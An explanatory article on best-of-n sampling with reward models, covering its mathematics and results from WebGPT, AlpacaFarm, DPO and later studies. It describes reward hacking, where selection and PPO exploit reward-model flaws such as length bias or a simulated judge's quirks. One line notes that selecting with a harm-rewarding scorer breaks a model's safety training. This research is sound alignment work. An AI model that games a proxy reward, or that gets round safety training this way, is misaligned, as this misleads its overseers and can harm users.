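# Best-of-n sampling against reward models as an alignment method

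## What best-of-n sampling is and how its results are measured

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program samples n responses to a prompt, scores each with a second model, and returns the one with the highest score. The second model, called a reward model, is trained on human judgments about which of two responses is better, so selecting by its scores shifts the output toward what people want. Researchers therefore count best-of-n as a method of alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. The main alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the same kind of reward model but adjusts the language model's weights until high-scoring responses become common.

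Best-of-n is appealing in practice because a team can start using it at once. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if human preferences change, a team using best-of-n only has to update the reward model, while a team using RLHF must also retrain the language model. However, best-of-n takes more compute for as long as the model is in use, because every answer requires n generations instead of one.

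### Sampling, scoring and selecting

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. A small early difference in the picks can lead to a quite different answer, and 16 runs of an open-ended prompt usually give 16 different texts. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so every run gives the same text and best-of-n sampling has no effect.

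The n responses are the candidates, and the unchanged language model that they come from is the reference model.

The reward model learns from human comparisons, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. The question is who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the second. A training set holds thousands of such pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response.

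To turn these choices into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training then adjusts the reward model r to make this loss small, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

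The function σ turns a score difference into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the judge prefers the chosen response, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two points, so training adjusts the reward model most on the pairs it gets badly wrong.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result of this formula, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Because each comparison involves a single prompt, the loss also doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. This isn't a problem for best-of-n, which only compares candidates for the same prompt.

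Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Engineers add a small layer to a language model that converts its internal representation of the last token into one number. They usually go through the training pairs only once, because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

With a reward model in hand, best-of-n takes three steps:

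1. Draw n candidates independently from the reference model.
2. Score each candidate, together with the prompt, with the reward model.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.

If four candidates score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first one.

OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as synonyms for best-of-n. Lambert reserves "rejection sampling" for a training method that generates and scores candidates in the same way, then fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring ones. In older papers, readers have to tell from context whether any training followed the selection. The term comes from computational statistics, where it means drawing samples from a simple distribution in place of one that is hard to sample from, and discarding those that fail a test.

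### The 2020 summarization experiments

Later papers commonly cite two OpenAI projects for the use of best-of-n sampling with language models and learned rewards. *WebGPT* (2021), by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes a question-answering system that browses the web. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on them. They used the reward models mainly for reinforcement learning, which took about 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter model.

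Best-of-n had a minor role in that project, as a way to test how reliable scoring rules remain when optimized against. Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, used different scoring rules to pick the best of up to 2,048, and measured how often people preferred the picks to human-written summaries. They compared three reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the overlap in wording with a reference summary. The preference rate peaked at a smaller n with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower.

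Best-of-n sampling has been described as an inefficient way to optimize, but it is well suited to comparing ROUGE with a reward model. It selects the highest-scoring sample, so only the order of the scores matters, and the comparison is fair even though the two use different scales.

### What follows from ranks alone

If only the order of the scores matters, many properties of best-of-n can be derived without reading any responses. Each possible response has a percentile u, the probability that a fresh sample from the reference model scores lower. A response at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of the reference model's samples. If no two responses tie and no single response has more than a tiny probability, the percentile of a fresh sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

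The best of n candidates falls below percentile u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n. The derivative, n·u^(n−1), is the density of the winners at percentile u. Single samples have a density of 1 at every percentile, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same reasoning and gives an exact version for models with a finite set of responses.

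With n = 16, the best response becomes 16 times as probable, one at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as probable, and the median response 2,048 times less probable. Only responses above roughly the 83rd percentile become more probable.

Best-of-n sampling can multiply a response's probability by at most n. A response that the reference model would produce once in a million samples appears at most 64 times in a million under best-of-64, however good it is. Best-of-n therefore depends on coverage, the probability that the reference model gives to good responses, and a better reward model cannot make up for low coverage.

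The same reasoning gives a win rate, which is the share of comparisons that one method's responses win against a stated opponent, according to a stated judge, with ties counting as half. If the opponent is one fresh sample from the reference model and the judge is the reward model that did the selecting, all n + 1 samples are equally likely to score highest. The selected response loses only if the fresh sample scores highest, which has probability 1/(n + 1), so its win rate is n/(n + 1).

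| n | Win rate against a fresh sample, same reward model as judge | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.636 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.835 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.175 |

### Distance from the reference model

The last column of the table shows how far selection has moved the output from what the reference model would normally produce. Researchers track this distance because a model that drifts far may lose abilities that the reward model does not test. They usually measure it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed a response's probability, averaged over the responses that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

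Under the no-ties assumption the factor is n·u^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u. The average of log u over winners is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

log n − (n−1)/n.

Keeping only the top 1/n of responses would make each of them n times as probable, which gives a divergence of exactly log n. Best-of-n has a lower divergence, by almost one nat when n is large, because a middling response can still be selected when the others in its batch are worse.

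Because KL distance grows roughly with the logarithm of n, adding candidates moves best-of-n away from the original model slowly. Going from 16 to 64 candidates quadruples the compute but adds only 1.34 nats. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarization, typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall; best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to get that far. However, the same KL distance may not bring the same benefit or damage under the two methods. When Stiennon and colleagues compared them at equal average reward, people rated the summaries as similar in quality, but the reinforcement-learning model was farther from its starting point in KL terms.

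For years, papers treated the formula as exact for any model; it appears in a footnote of the 2020 summarization paper. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n candidates are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. The good response's probability can at most double, from one half to one, so the true divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, for every n. The formula gives 3.175 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

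Similarly, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). In the two-response model, it levels off at 75% as n grows, because half of the fresh samples are also good and those comparisons are ties, which count as half a win.

How much this matters depends on the prompt. If no response has a probability above δ, the error in the KL formula is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For a paragraph-length answer whose most likely wording has a one-in-a-million chance, the error is less than 0.01 nats at n = 64. For "What is the capital of France?", where a few short answers take most of the probability, Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was clearly too high with about 20 candidates from Google's Gemma 9B model. They propose an estimate that also uses the reference model's probability for the selected response, and it follows the true value closely in their tests. Published curves that relied on the formula overstated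 best-of-n's drift, so the real trade-off is at least as good as they showed.

Papers report win rate and KL divergence together because either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, showed that best-of-n gives essentially the best win rate available at its KL divergence from the reference model, and that it is closely related to RLHF. The standard RLHF objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence, and its ideal solution multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). Replacing the reward with log u and β with 1/(n−1) turns that factor into u^(n−1), which is the best-of-n multiplier up to a constant.

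### Why another judge has to decide

The optimality result and the win rates in the table share a weakness because both use the selecting reward model to decide which response wins, and the derivation doesn't require that model to be any good. A scorer that assigned every possible response a fixed random number would rank its pick from 64 candidates above a fresh sample 98.5% of the time, but human readers would prefer the pick only half the time. An attacker could also use a scorer that rewards harmful answers, and Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n then becomes an effective way to break a model's safety training.

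Real reward models fall somewhere between a random scorer and a faithful one. The larger reward model in the 2020 summarization project agreed with human labelers about as often as the labelers agreed with one another, but it also made odd errors. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher less than 67% of the time. In about four cases out of ten, the model scored a post's title higher when it was written twice. A smaller reward model usually gave summaries a higher score when Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?", even though the summaries came from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice.

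Best-of-n tends to select responses that the reward model overrates. An overrated response that turns up once in 50 samples is rare in ordinary use, but a pool of 64 candidates will often contain one, and its inflated score helps it win. Researchers therefore call the score used for selection the proxy reward, meaning a stand-in for the quality they care about. Overoptimization begins when further increases in the proxy reward bring lower true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

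A meaningful result therefore needs a judge that was not used for selection. Human raters are the natural choice, and their ratings give much lower win rates than the rank formula. At n = 64, Nakano and colleagues measured a human win rate of 68% over single samples, compared with 98.5% from the formula. But human ratings are noisy and expensive, so many experiments instead use a second reward model trained on different comparisons. This model will also miss some errors, particularly any it shares with the first because both learned from the same kind of labelers.

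### Estimating every n from one pool

Even when the second judge is easy to run, measuring best-of-n by running it repeatedly wastes samples. One run of best-of-64 takes 64 responses and yields one winner to judge. A hundred runs take 6,400 responses for one prompt, and measuring best-of-16 the same way requires a new set of runs.

Nakano and colleagues describe a better method in an appendix to their paper. It starts with one pool of m responses to the prompt, all scored by both the selecting reward model and the second judge. In every possible group of n responses from the pool, the winner is the response with the highest selecting score. The estimate is the average of the second judge's scores for these winners. Each group is a valid run of best-of-n, so the estimate is unbiased even though the groups overlap, meaning that over many pools it neither overstates nor understates the true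 expected score on average.

Nobody has to list the groups. Sort the pool from worst to best by the selecting score. The response at rank i wins a group if the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 responses below it. Its weight is the number of such groups divided by the number of all groups:

weight of rank i = C(i−1, n−1) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

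With a pool of four responses and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked response wins none of them, the next wins one, the next wins two and the top response wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The table shows this calculation for every n up to four, using invented scores of 2, 5, 6 and 3 from the second judge.

| | Rank 1 (worst) | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 (best) | Estimated score |
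|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge's score | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | |
| Weights for n = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4.00 |
| Weights for n = 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4.33 |
| Weights for n = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3.75 |
| Weights for n = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

In this example, the second judge gives a fairly low score to the response the reward model scores highest, so the estimate rises at n = 2 and then falls. One pool of four responses was enough to estimate the whole curve. Estimates for large n are noisier, since the estimate at n = m uses only one response's score, and researchers reduce this noise by averaging over many prompts.

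The estimator cannot correct errors in the second judge's scores. Nakano and colleagues used a validation reward model, trained on a separate part of their data, and found that its scores predicted human preference well up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate human preference at large enough n, where selection would begin to exploit errors that the two reward models share.

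## WebGPT's choice among 64 answers

The 2020 summarization project used best-of-n mainly to test scoring rules. A year later, OpenAI used it to produce the answers of a working system, WebGPT, which it presented as a prototype that copies how people research a question online. WebGPT searches the web, follows links, collects passages and writes a short answer with references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

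### How the system produced its candidates

WebGPT started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in versions with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could read and summarize text, but it had not been trained on the commands of the text-only browser that OpenAI built for it. Contractors therefore recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of themselves answering questions with the browser, each taking around 15 minutes. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce their commands, a method called behavior cloning.

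At each step, the cloned model receives a text summary of the question, the passages quoted so far, its past actions and the visible part of the current page. It outputs one command, such as a search, a click or a quotation. After at most 100 actions, browsing ends and the model writes an answer from the question and its quotations.

Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model on 16,000 of a separate set of about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and kept the rest for evaluation. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. Labelers judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported the claims in each answer. They did not have to determine for themselves whether a claim was true, which would have been difficult and subjective. Training used only the final verdict of better, worse or equally good. The model scores an answer together with its question and references.

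For best-of-n, the program repeated the whole process 4, 16 or 64 times at a temperature of 0.8 and returned the answer with the highest score. Each answer came from a complete browsing run with its own searches and quotations, so best-of-64 could take up to 6,400 browser actions for one question.

In a side experiment, Nakano and colleagues drew 64 answers from the 175B cloned model to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on a specific other culture, so there were few answers from any other point of view to select. The answer with the highest reward did add a qualification, but only that there is no typical *American* wedding.

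### The human evaluations

Labelers preferred the 175B best-of-64 system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A model that only imitates its demonstrators should not be expected to exceed 50%, although it might by making fewer careless mistakes. The result suggests that using human comparisons to select answers added something the demonstrations lacked.

The same system beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues removed the references from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors as judges, giving them only brief instructions. The researchers consider this result less meaningful than the 56%. Facts are hard to check without references, and the judges may have recognized the Reddit answer by its style. Many ELI5 questions also attract only a few low-effort replies, so the Reddit answer was sometimes weak.

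The system did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, the best-of-64 system answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". About 98% of the comparisons involved ELI5 questions, so the reward model had little training on trick questions. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their procedure rewards references that labelers find convincing, even when they give a one-sided picture of the evidence.

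The comparison with single answers from the same 175B cloned model is the clearest measure of selection itself, because the two sides differ only in the choice among 64 candidates. Labelers preferred the selected answer 68% of the time. OpenAI reported that best-of-4 also gave a significant boost.

### Why selection beat reinforcement learning

Nakano and colleagues also trained the cloned model by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Labelers preferred the resulting model's answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that best-of-64 would beat the reinforcement-learning model about 61% of the time. Drawing the best-of-n candidates from the reinforcement-learning model was hardly better than drawing them from the cloned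 model.

The paper offers several explanations, but the experiment directly supports only one. A best-of-64 answer uses 64 times as many runs as an answer from the reinforcement-learning model, so it may win because it has more attempts. The combined system allows a comparison with equal numbers of attempts. The reinforcement-learning model beat the cloned model when each had one attempt, but neither was clearly better when both had the same larger number. Best-of-n's lead over reinforcement learning therefore depended on the extra attempts.

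This does not show how those attempts helped. Nakano and colleagues point out that the web is unpredictable. In a single run, WebGPT has to choose links before seeing the pages behind them. Over 64 runs, it can visit many more sites, and the reward model scores the answers after the browsing is done. But each new answer involved both new pages and new writing, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Writing 64 answers from one fixed set of quotations would have done so. During the paper's work on reinforcement learning, the writing phase explained slightly more of the variation in reward than the browsing phase did, although it took far fewer steps. This suggests that better writing probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

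Another explanation is the reward model's training data. Most of the answers that labelers compared came from cloned models, with or without best-of-n, so the reward model was trained on the kind of answer that best-of-n selects. Reinforcement learning could move toward answers unlike those in its training data, where the reward model's scores were less reliable. Consistent with this, the validation reward model predicted human preferences well except after reinforcement learning. But the 175B reinforcement-learning model had also moved about 12 nats from its starting point, compared with at most 3.2 for best-of-64. Stronger optimization could have exposed the reward model's errors even if the training data had been balanced. To separate these explanations, the team would have had to collect comparisons of the reinforcement-learning model's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues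 later compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning under more controlled conditions.

Tuning may have mattered too. Reinforcement learning has many settings, including the size of each update and the point at which to stop, while best-of-n needs little beyond a temperature and a value of n. The 58% comes from one configuration, and a better one might have scored higher. Nakano and colleagues had already closed much of the original gap between the cloned model and the reinforcement-learning model by carefully tuning the cloned model's temperature and training length.

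The WebGPT paper suggests two reasons why combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection gave a weak result. Both methods exploit the same reward model, including its mistakes, and reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, so there is less to select from. The experiment does not distinguish between these reasons.

### From 98.5% to 68%

If comparisons were decided by the scores of the reward model that selected the answers, best-of-64 would win 98.5% of the time against single answers. Its win rate with human labelers was 68%. Some of this gap would remain even with a perfect selector, because human judgments are noisy. The project's labelers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and they could declare a tie, which pulls the win rate toward 50%.

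A rough calculation shows how much noise could matter. Suppose that each labeler independently sides with the truly better answer with probability p, whichever pair is shown. Two labelers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this to 0.73 gives a p of about 0.84. A selector whose choice really was better in 98.5% of comparisons would then win only

0.985 × 0.84 + 0.015 × 0.16 ≈ 0.83,

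or 83% of them. The true ceiling is probably higher. People disagree most about close pairs, and the true best of 64 answers would often be clearly better than an ordinary one. Even so, it would stay below 98.5%.

On this estimate, noise in the final judgments explains at most about half of the gap, and the reward model's errors explain the remaining 15 points or more. The two causes are connected because the reward model learned from the same inconsistent labelers. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling its parameters raised it by about 0.4%.

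### More samples or a larger model

A team with a fixed amount of computation per answer can sample a small model many times or a large model a few times. Nakano and colleagues tested combinations of model size and n, pairing each answering model with a reward model of the same size. They scored the results with the 175B validation reward model to avoid paying for human judgments of every combination.

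The cost of one run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, provided that the runs are about equally long. Multiplying parameters by candidates therefore gives a rough comparison of costs:

| System | Parameters × candidates (billions) |
|---|---|
| 760M, best-of-4 | 3 |
| 13B, single answer | 13 |
| 175B, single answer | 175 |
| 13B, best-of-16 | 208 |
| 175B, best-of-64 | 11,200 |

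The three best-of-n systems in the table are the ones Nakano and colleagues chose for their main evaluations. All three lie on the estimated efficient frontier, which means that no combination of model size and n that used less computation scored higher. A single answer from the 175B model takes slightly less computation than best-of-16 from the 13B model, so it cannot have scored higher, even though the 175B model is about 13 times as large.

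The paper's general finding is that some best-of-n sampling is efficient, "but not too much". Part of the reason is that the win rate predicted from ranks rises by 30 points when n goes from 1 to 4, which takes three extra runs, but by only about 4 points when n goes from 16 to 64, which takes 48. Larger pools also contain more answers that the reward model overrates. At some point, a larger model is a better use of the same computation, which is why the efficient n grew with model size.

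Doubling the answering model's parameters raised its validation score by about 0.09 points, although the trend was noisy. At that rate, going from 760M to 175B parameters adds about 0.7 points. The 68% win rate from choosing among 64 answers corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points on the same scale, so choosing improved the answers roughly as much as making the model 230 times larger.

All of these figures exclude the compute used for training. Reinforcement learning uses its compute before the system is deployed, and Nakano and colleagues still saw some benefit from it when little compute was available for each answer.

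### Browsing assistants since WebGPT

WebGPT learned to browse mainly by imitation, while later assistants learned through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes an assistant that searches the web for many steps and writes a report. It runs on an early version of o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and was trained with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks to search, click and scroll. During training, a second reasoning model graded its responses against the correct answer when one was known, and against a written list of criteria when the task was open-ended.

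Google took a similar approach. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, attribute their agent's accuracy to larger-scale reinforcement learning for multi-step search. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, describe a version that uses more computation to keep searching and refining its report. WebGPT's best-of-64 system instead used its additional computation to run separate attempts and kept only one.

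Parallel runs are still useful. Haas and Basu Mallick compared how often their agent solved a question in one attempt with how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded, and took the difference as evidence for exploring several paths. A system has to recognize which attempt succeeded to turn that difference into better answers.

In *TRACE*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) trained a small selector for this purpose. It learned from labels of correct and incorrect answers instead of human preferences, and it can use the evidence found in one run to judge another. They tested it on three benchmarks that require long searches, with 16 runs per question from each of two search agents. Single runs were correct 59.7% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer raised this to 75.5%, and the selector reached 78.6%. When they removed the connections between runs, the selector had to assess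 each run's evidence separately, as WebGPT's reward model did, and its accuracy fell to 72.7%, lower than taking the most common answer.

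## AlpacaFarm and best-of-n as a baseline

Best-of-64 improved WebGPT's answers more than reinforcement learning did, with human win rates of 68% versus 58%. Researchers now often use best-of-n as a simple baseline that new preference-learning methods should be able to beat.

One reason is that best-of-n has no training run that could fail. Reinforcement learning can become unstable or drift toward responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. The most common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits the size of each update to reduce this risk, but it is still hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the training or from the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that best-of-n "decouples the quality of the reward model from the PPO optimization".

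Best-of-n can also use the same reward model as reinforcement learning, so it shows how much that reward model can improve outputs without further training of the language model. If a trained model does worse than best-of-n, its training probably missed some of the improvement available from the reward model.

### How AlpacaFarm simulated human judges

Comparing many methods this way is expensive if people have to judge every answer. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator at Stanford that uses language models as judges instead, then tested it by repeating the main experiments with people.

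The reference model in AlpacaFarm was SFT 10k, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers to 10,000 instructions. SFT 10k wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and judges marked the better answer in each pair.

The simulated judges were 13 combinations of a prompt and an OpenAI model. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older model. Two of the GPT-4 prompts included an explicit instruction to prefer long or short answers, to imitate differences in taste. People are also inconsistent, so Dubois and colleagues reversed a quarter of the simulated labels before using them for training. They left this noise out of the final evaluation. Without it, the simulated judges agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person. A thousand judgments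 cost $12 from the simulated judges and $300 from people.

The human judges were 16 crowdworkers, whom the researchers chose from 34 applicants with a test of 25 comparisons.

In the study, best-of-n, PPO, expert iteration and Quark use a reward model. Expert iteration fine-tunes the reference model on responses that best-of-n selected, and Quark repeatedly trains on the highest-scoring group of the model's own samples. The other three methods learn directly from the labeled pairs. Binary FeedME fine-tunes on the preferred answers. Binary reward conditioning trains on both answers, with a marker for which one the judge preferred, and then uses the marker to request preferred answers from the model. The third is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues.

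Every method answered 805 new instructions, and the judges compared its answers with Davinci003's. The default for best-of-n was n = 1,024.

| Method | Win rate, simulated labels and judges | Win rate, human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k (more example answers) | 39.2% | 40.7% |
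| SFT 10k (reference model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark | 35.6% | not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4% | not tested |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The methods that learn from preferences were trained separately on each kind of label, so both the training labels and the final judge differ between columns. The two SFT models used no preference labels, so only the judge differs for them.

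### What selection supplied

With human labels, best-of-n raised the reference model's win rate by 6.4 points and PPO raised it by 10.8. Best-of-n therefore achieved about 60% of PPO's gain with human labels, compared with about 80% in the simulation. PPO's lead in the simulation is only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Its 4.4-point lead with human labels is better evidence, but is still less than two standard errors of the difference.

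The baseline also helps explain why other methods did badly. Quark's rewards rose during training, but the finished model was no better than the reference model. Best-of-n gained more than eight points in the same simulation, so the problem was probably in Quark's training. Expert iteration trained on the responses that best-of-n selected, but scored three to five points lower than best-of-n.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that learning a separate reward model may be important, because FeedME and reward conditioning did not improve on the reference model. The DPO result weakens this explanation, since DPO has no separate reward model but tied with PPO in the simulation.

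Best-of-n also helped explain why answers grew longer. The reference model's answers averaged 278 characters. With human labels, the answers selected by best-of-16 averaged 565 characters, and the PPO model's averaged 683 after 40 training steps. Since best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, its longer answers must result from the reward model scoring longer answers higher. The reward model learned this from preference labels, in which people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated judges 64%. Some of the gain from both methods may therefore reflect length rather than better content. Dubois and colleagues still found invented facts in the longer answers.

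### One model, two judges

The methods ranked in almost the same order in the simulation as with people, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. This supports using the simulator to choose between methods. It does not show that people will like the answers of a model trained in the simulator, which the researchers tested separately with human judges.

The table below lists the human results, and adds the simulated judges' figures from the main experiment where they exist.

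| Method | Source of training labels | Simulated judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | People | – | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | People | – | 51% |
| PPO | A single GPT-4 prompt | – | 50% |
| SFT 10k (reference model) | None | 36.7% | 44% |
| PPO | Simulated judges | 46.8% | 43% |

PPO trained on simulated labels beat the reference model by ten points when simulated judges compared them, but had no lead when people did. The same simulated judges had labeled the data for its reward model, so PPO had learned to satisfy them in particular. A paper that reported only the simulated results would have claimed a clear improvement that people did not find.

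The choice of judge also affected whether PPO or best-of-n ranked higher. When GPT-4 with a single prompt provided both the preference labels and the evaluations, best-of-1024 did much better than PPO, whereas PPO ranked higher with people. This judge was much more consistent than people are, which made its preferences easy for a reward model to learn, and the win rate kept rising as n grew. Dubois and colleagues also tested reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels. Large values of n lowered the win rate only at 25% and 35%.

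### The best of 128 in the DPO paper

The DPO paper appeared in the same month as AlpacaFarm, May 2023. DPO builds on the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation around: if a model is the ideal solution for some reward, its probabilities reveal that reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. The language model can then learn directly from the preference pairs by minimizing

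loss = −log σ( β·log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β·log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ),

where π is a response's probability under the model in training and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs no reward model and no sampling.

For the best-of-n baseline, the team trained a separate reward model on the same preferences. They tried n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128 on summarizing Reddit posts and writing single replies in a dialogue. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones, and the replies with those that people had preferred in the dialogue dataset. The gains leveled off at roughly 64 to 128 candidates.

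On summaries, DPO won 61% of comparisons at its best temperature and PPO won 57%. DPO's best result was also higher than best-of-n's. On dialogue, DPO matched or beat best-of-128 while drawing one sample per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues considered best-of-n a strong baseline but thought it required too much computation for practical use, even at moderate n.

In the dialogue experiment, best-of-128 also served as a rough substitute for PPO. The team had tested a publicly available PPO model but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it did better than Pythia-2.8B, the untuned base model for their own DPO model. They justified the substitution by arguing that best-of-n and PPO optimize the same reward. This argument is weak because best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning in WebGPT and worse in AlpacaFarm, and the two methods do not exploit a reward model equally even at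 the same KL divergence. The experiment shows that DPO could match best-of-128, but not how it would compare with well-tuned PPO on dialogue.

The paper also shows how much an automatic judge's instructions matter. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when it was asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when it was asked just for the important points. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results, but without a human check, either prompt would have looked reasonable.

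### The baseline in 2025 and 2026

The models in these two papers had at most 7 billion parameters and are now long out of date, but best-of-n is still a common baseline. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) compared it with a method called Best-of-Nash, which uses a model that predicts which of two candidates people would prefer. Best-of-Nash compares every pair of candidates instead of scoring each one separately. It then picks a candidate at random, with probabilities set so that no single candidate would beat the pick more than half the time.

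The reward model and the pairwise model started from the same 4-billion-parameter language model and were trained on the same data. Each method chose from 128 candidates for each prompt from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no part in the selection, compared the choices with responses that people had preferred. A random candidate won 47% of the time, best-of-n 64% and Best-of-Nash 68%. The evaluation protocol uses 100 prompts per dataset, so Best-of-Nash's four-point lead over best-of-n amounts to four extra wins and could be chance.

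A further test suggests that the more elaborate selection rule, Best-of-Nash, contributed little. Hosseini and colleagues also ran best-of-n with a different score, each candidate's average predicted chance of beating the others. With 64 candidates and another pairwise model, this won 67.9% of comparisons on HelpSteer2, against 68.8% for Best-of-Nash. In 74% of the candidate pools they examined, one candidate beat every other, and both rules return that candidate. They argue that Best-of-Nash is still worthwhile for the remaining pools, where choosing by the average has no guarantee.

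Best-of-n did less well in *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025). Their method, QAlign, starts with one response, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It keeps or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on the change in reward. After many such steps, it returns the most common answer, or for open-ended tasks the response most similar to the others. The researchers compared error rates across a range of compute budgets, instead of at a single n, on five benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. With a general-purpose reward model, QAlign had lower error than best-of-n, majority voting and a DPO-trained model. As they added samples, best-of-n improved less and less and sometimes got worse.

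Other researchers hold n fixed and use best-of-n to compare reward models. *reWordBench* (2025) describes a way to make reward models less sensitive to changes in wording, and tests it by using an ordinary reward model and a more robust one to choose the best of 64 responses. The robust model chose better responses, as judged by Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

### Rules for a fair comparison

The judge should be independent of the scores or labels that a method optimizes. One test in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does not meet this standard, because the reward model that labeled the training data also judges the results. It scores eight responses from the trained model and eight from the base model, and the model with the highest-scoring response wins. The paper also uses standard benchmarks to check whether general ability fell as rewards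 rose.

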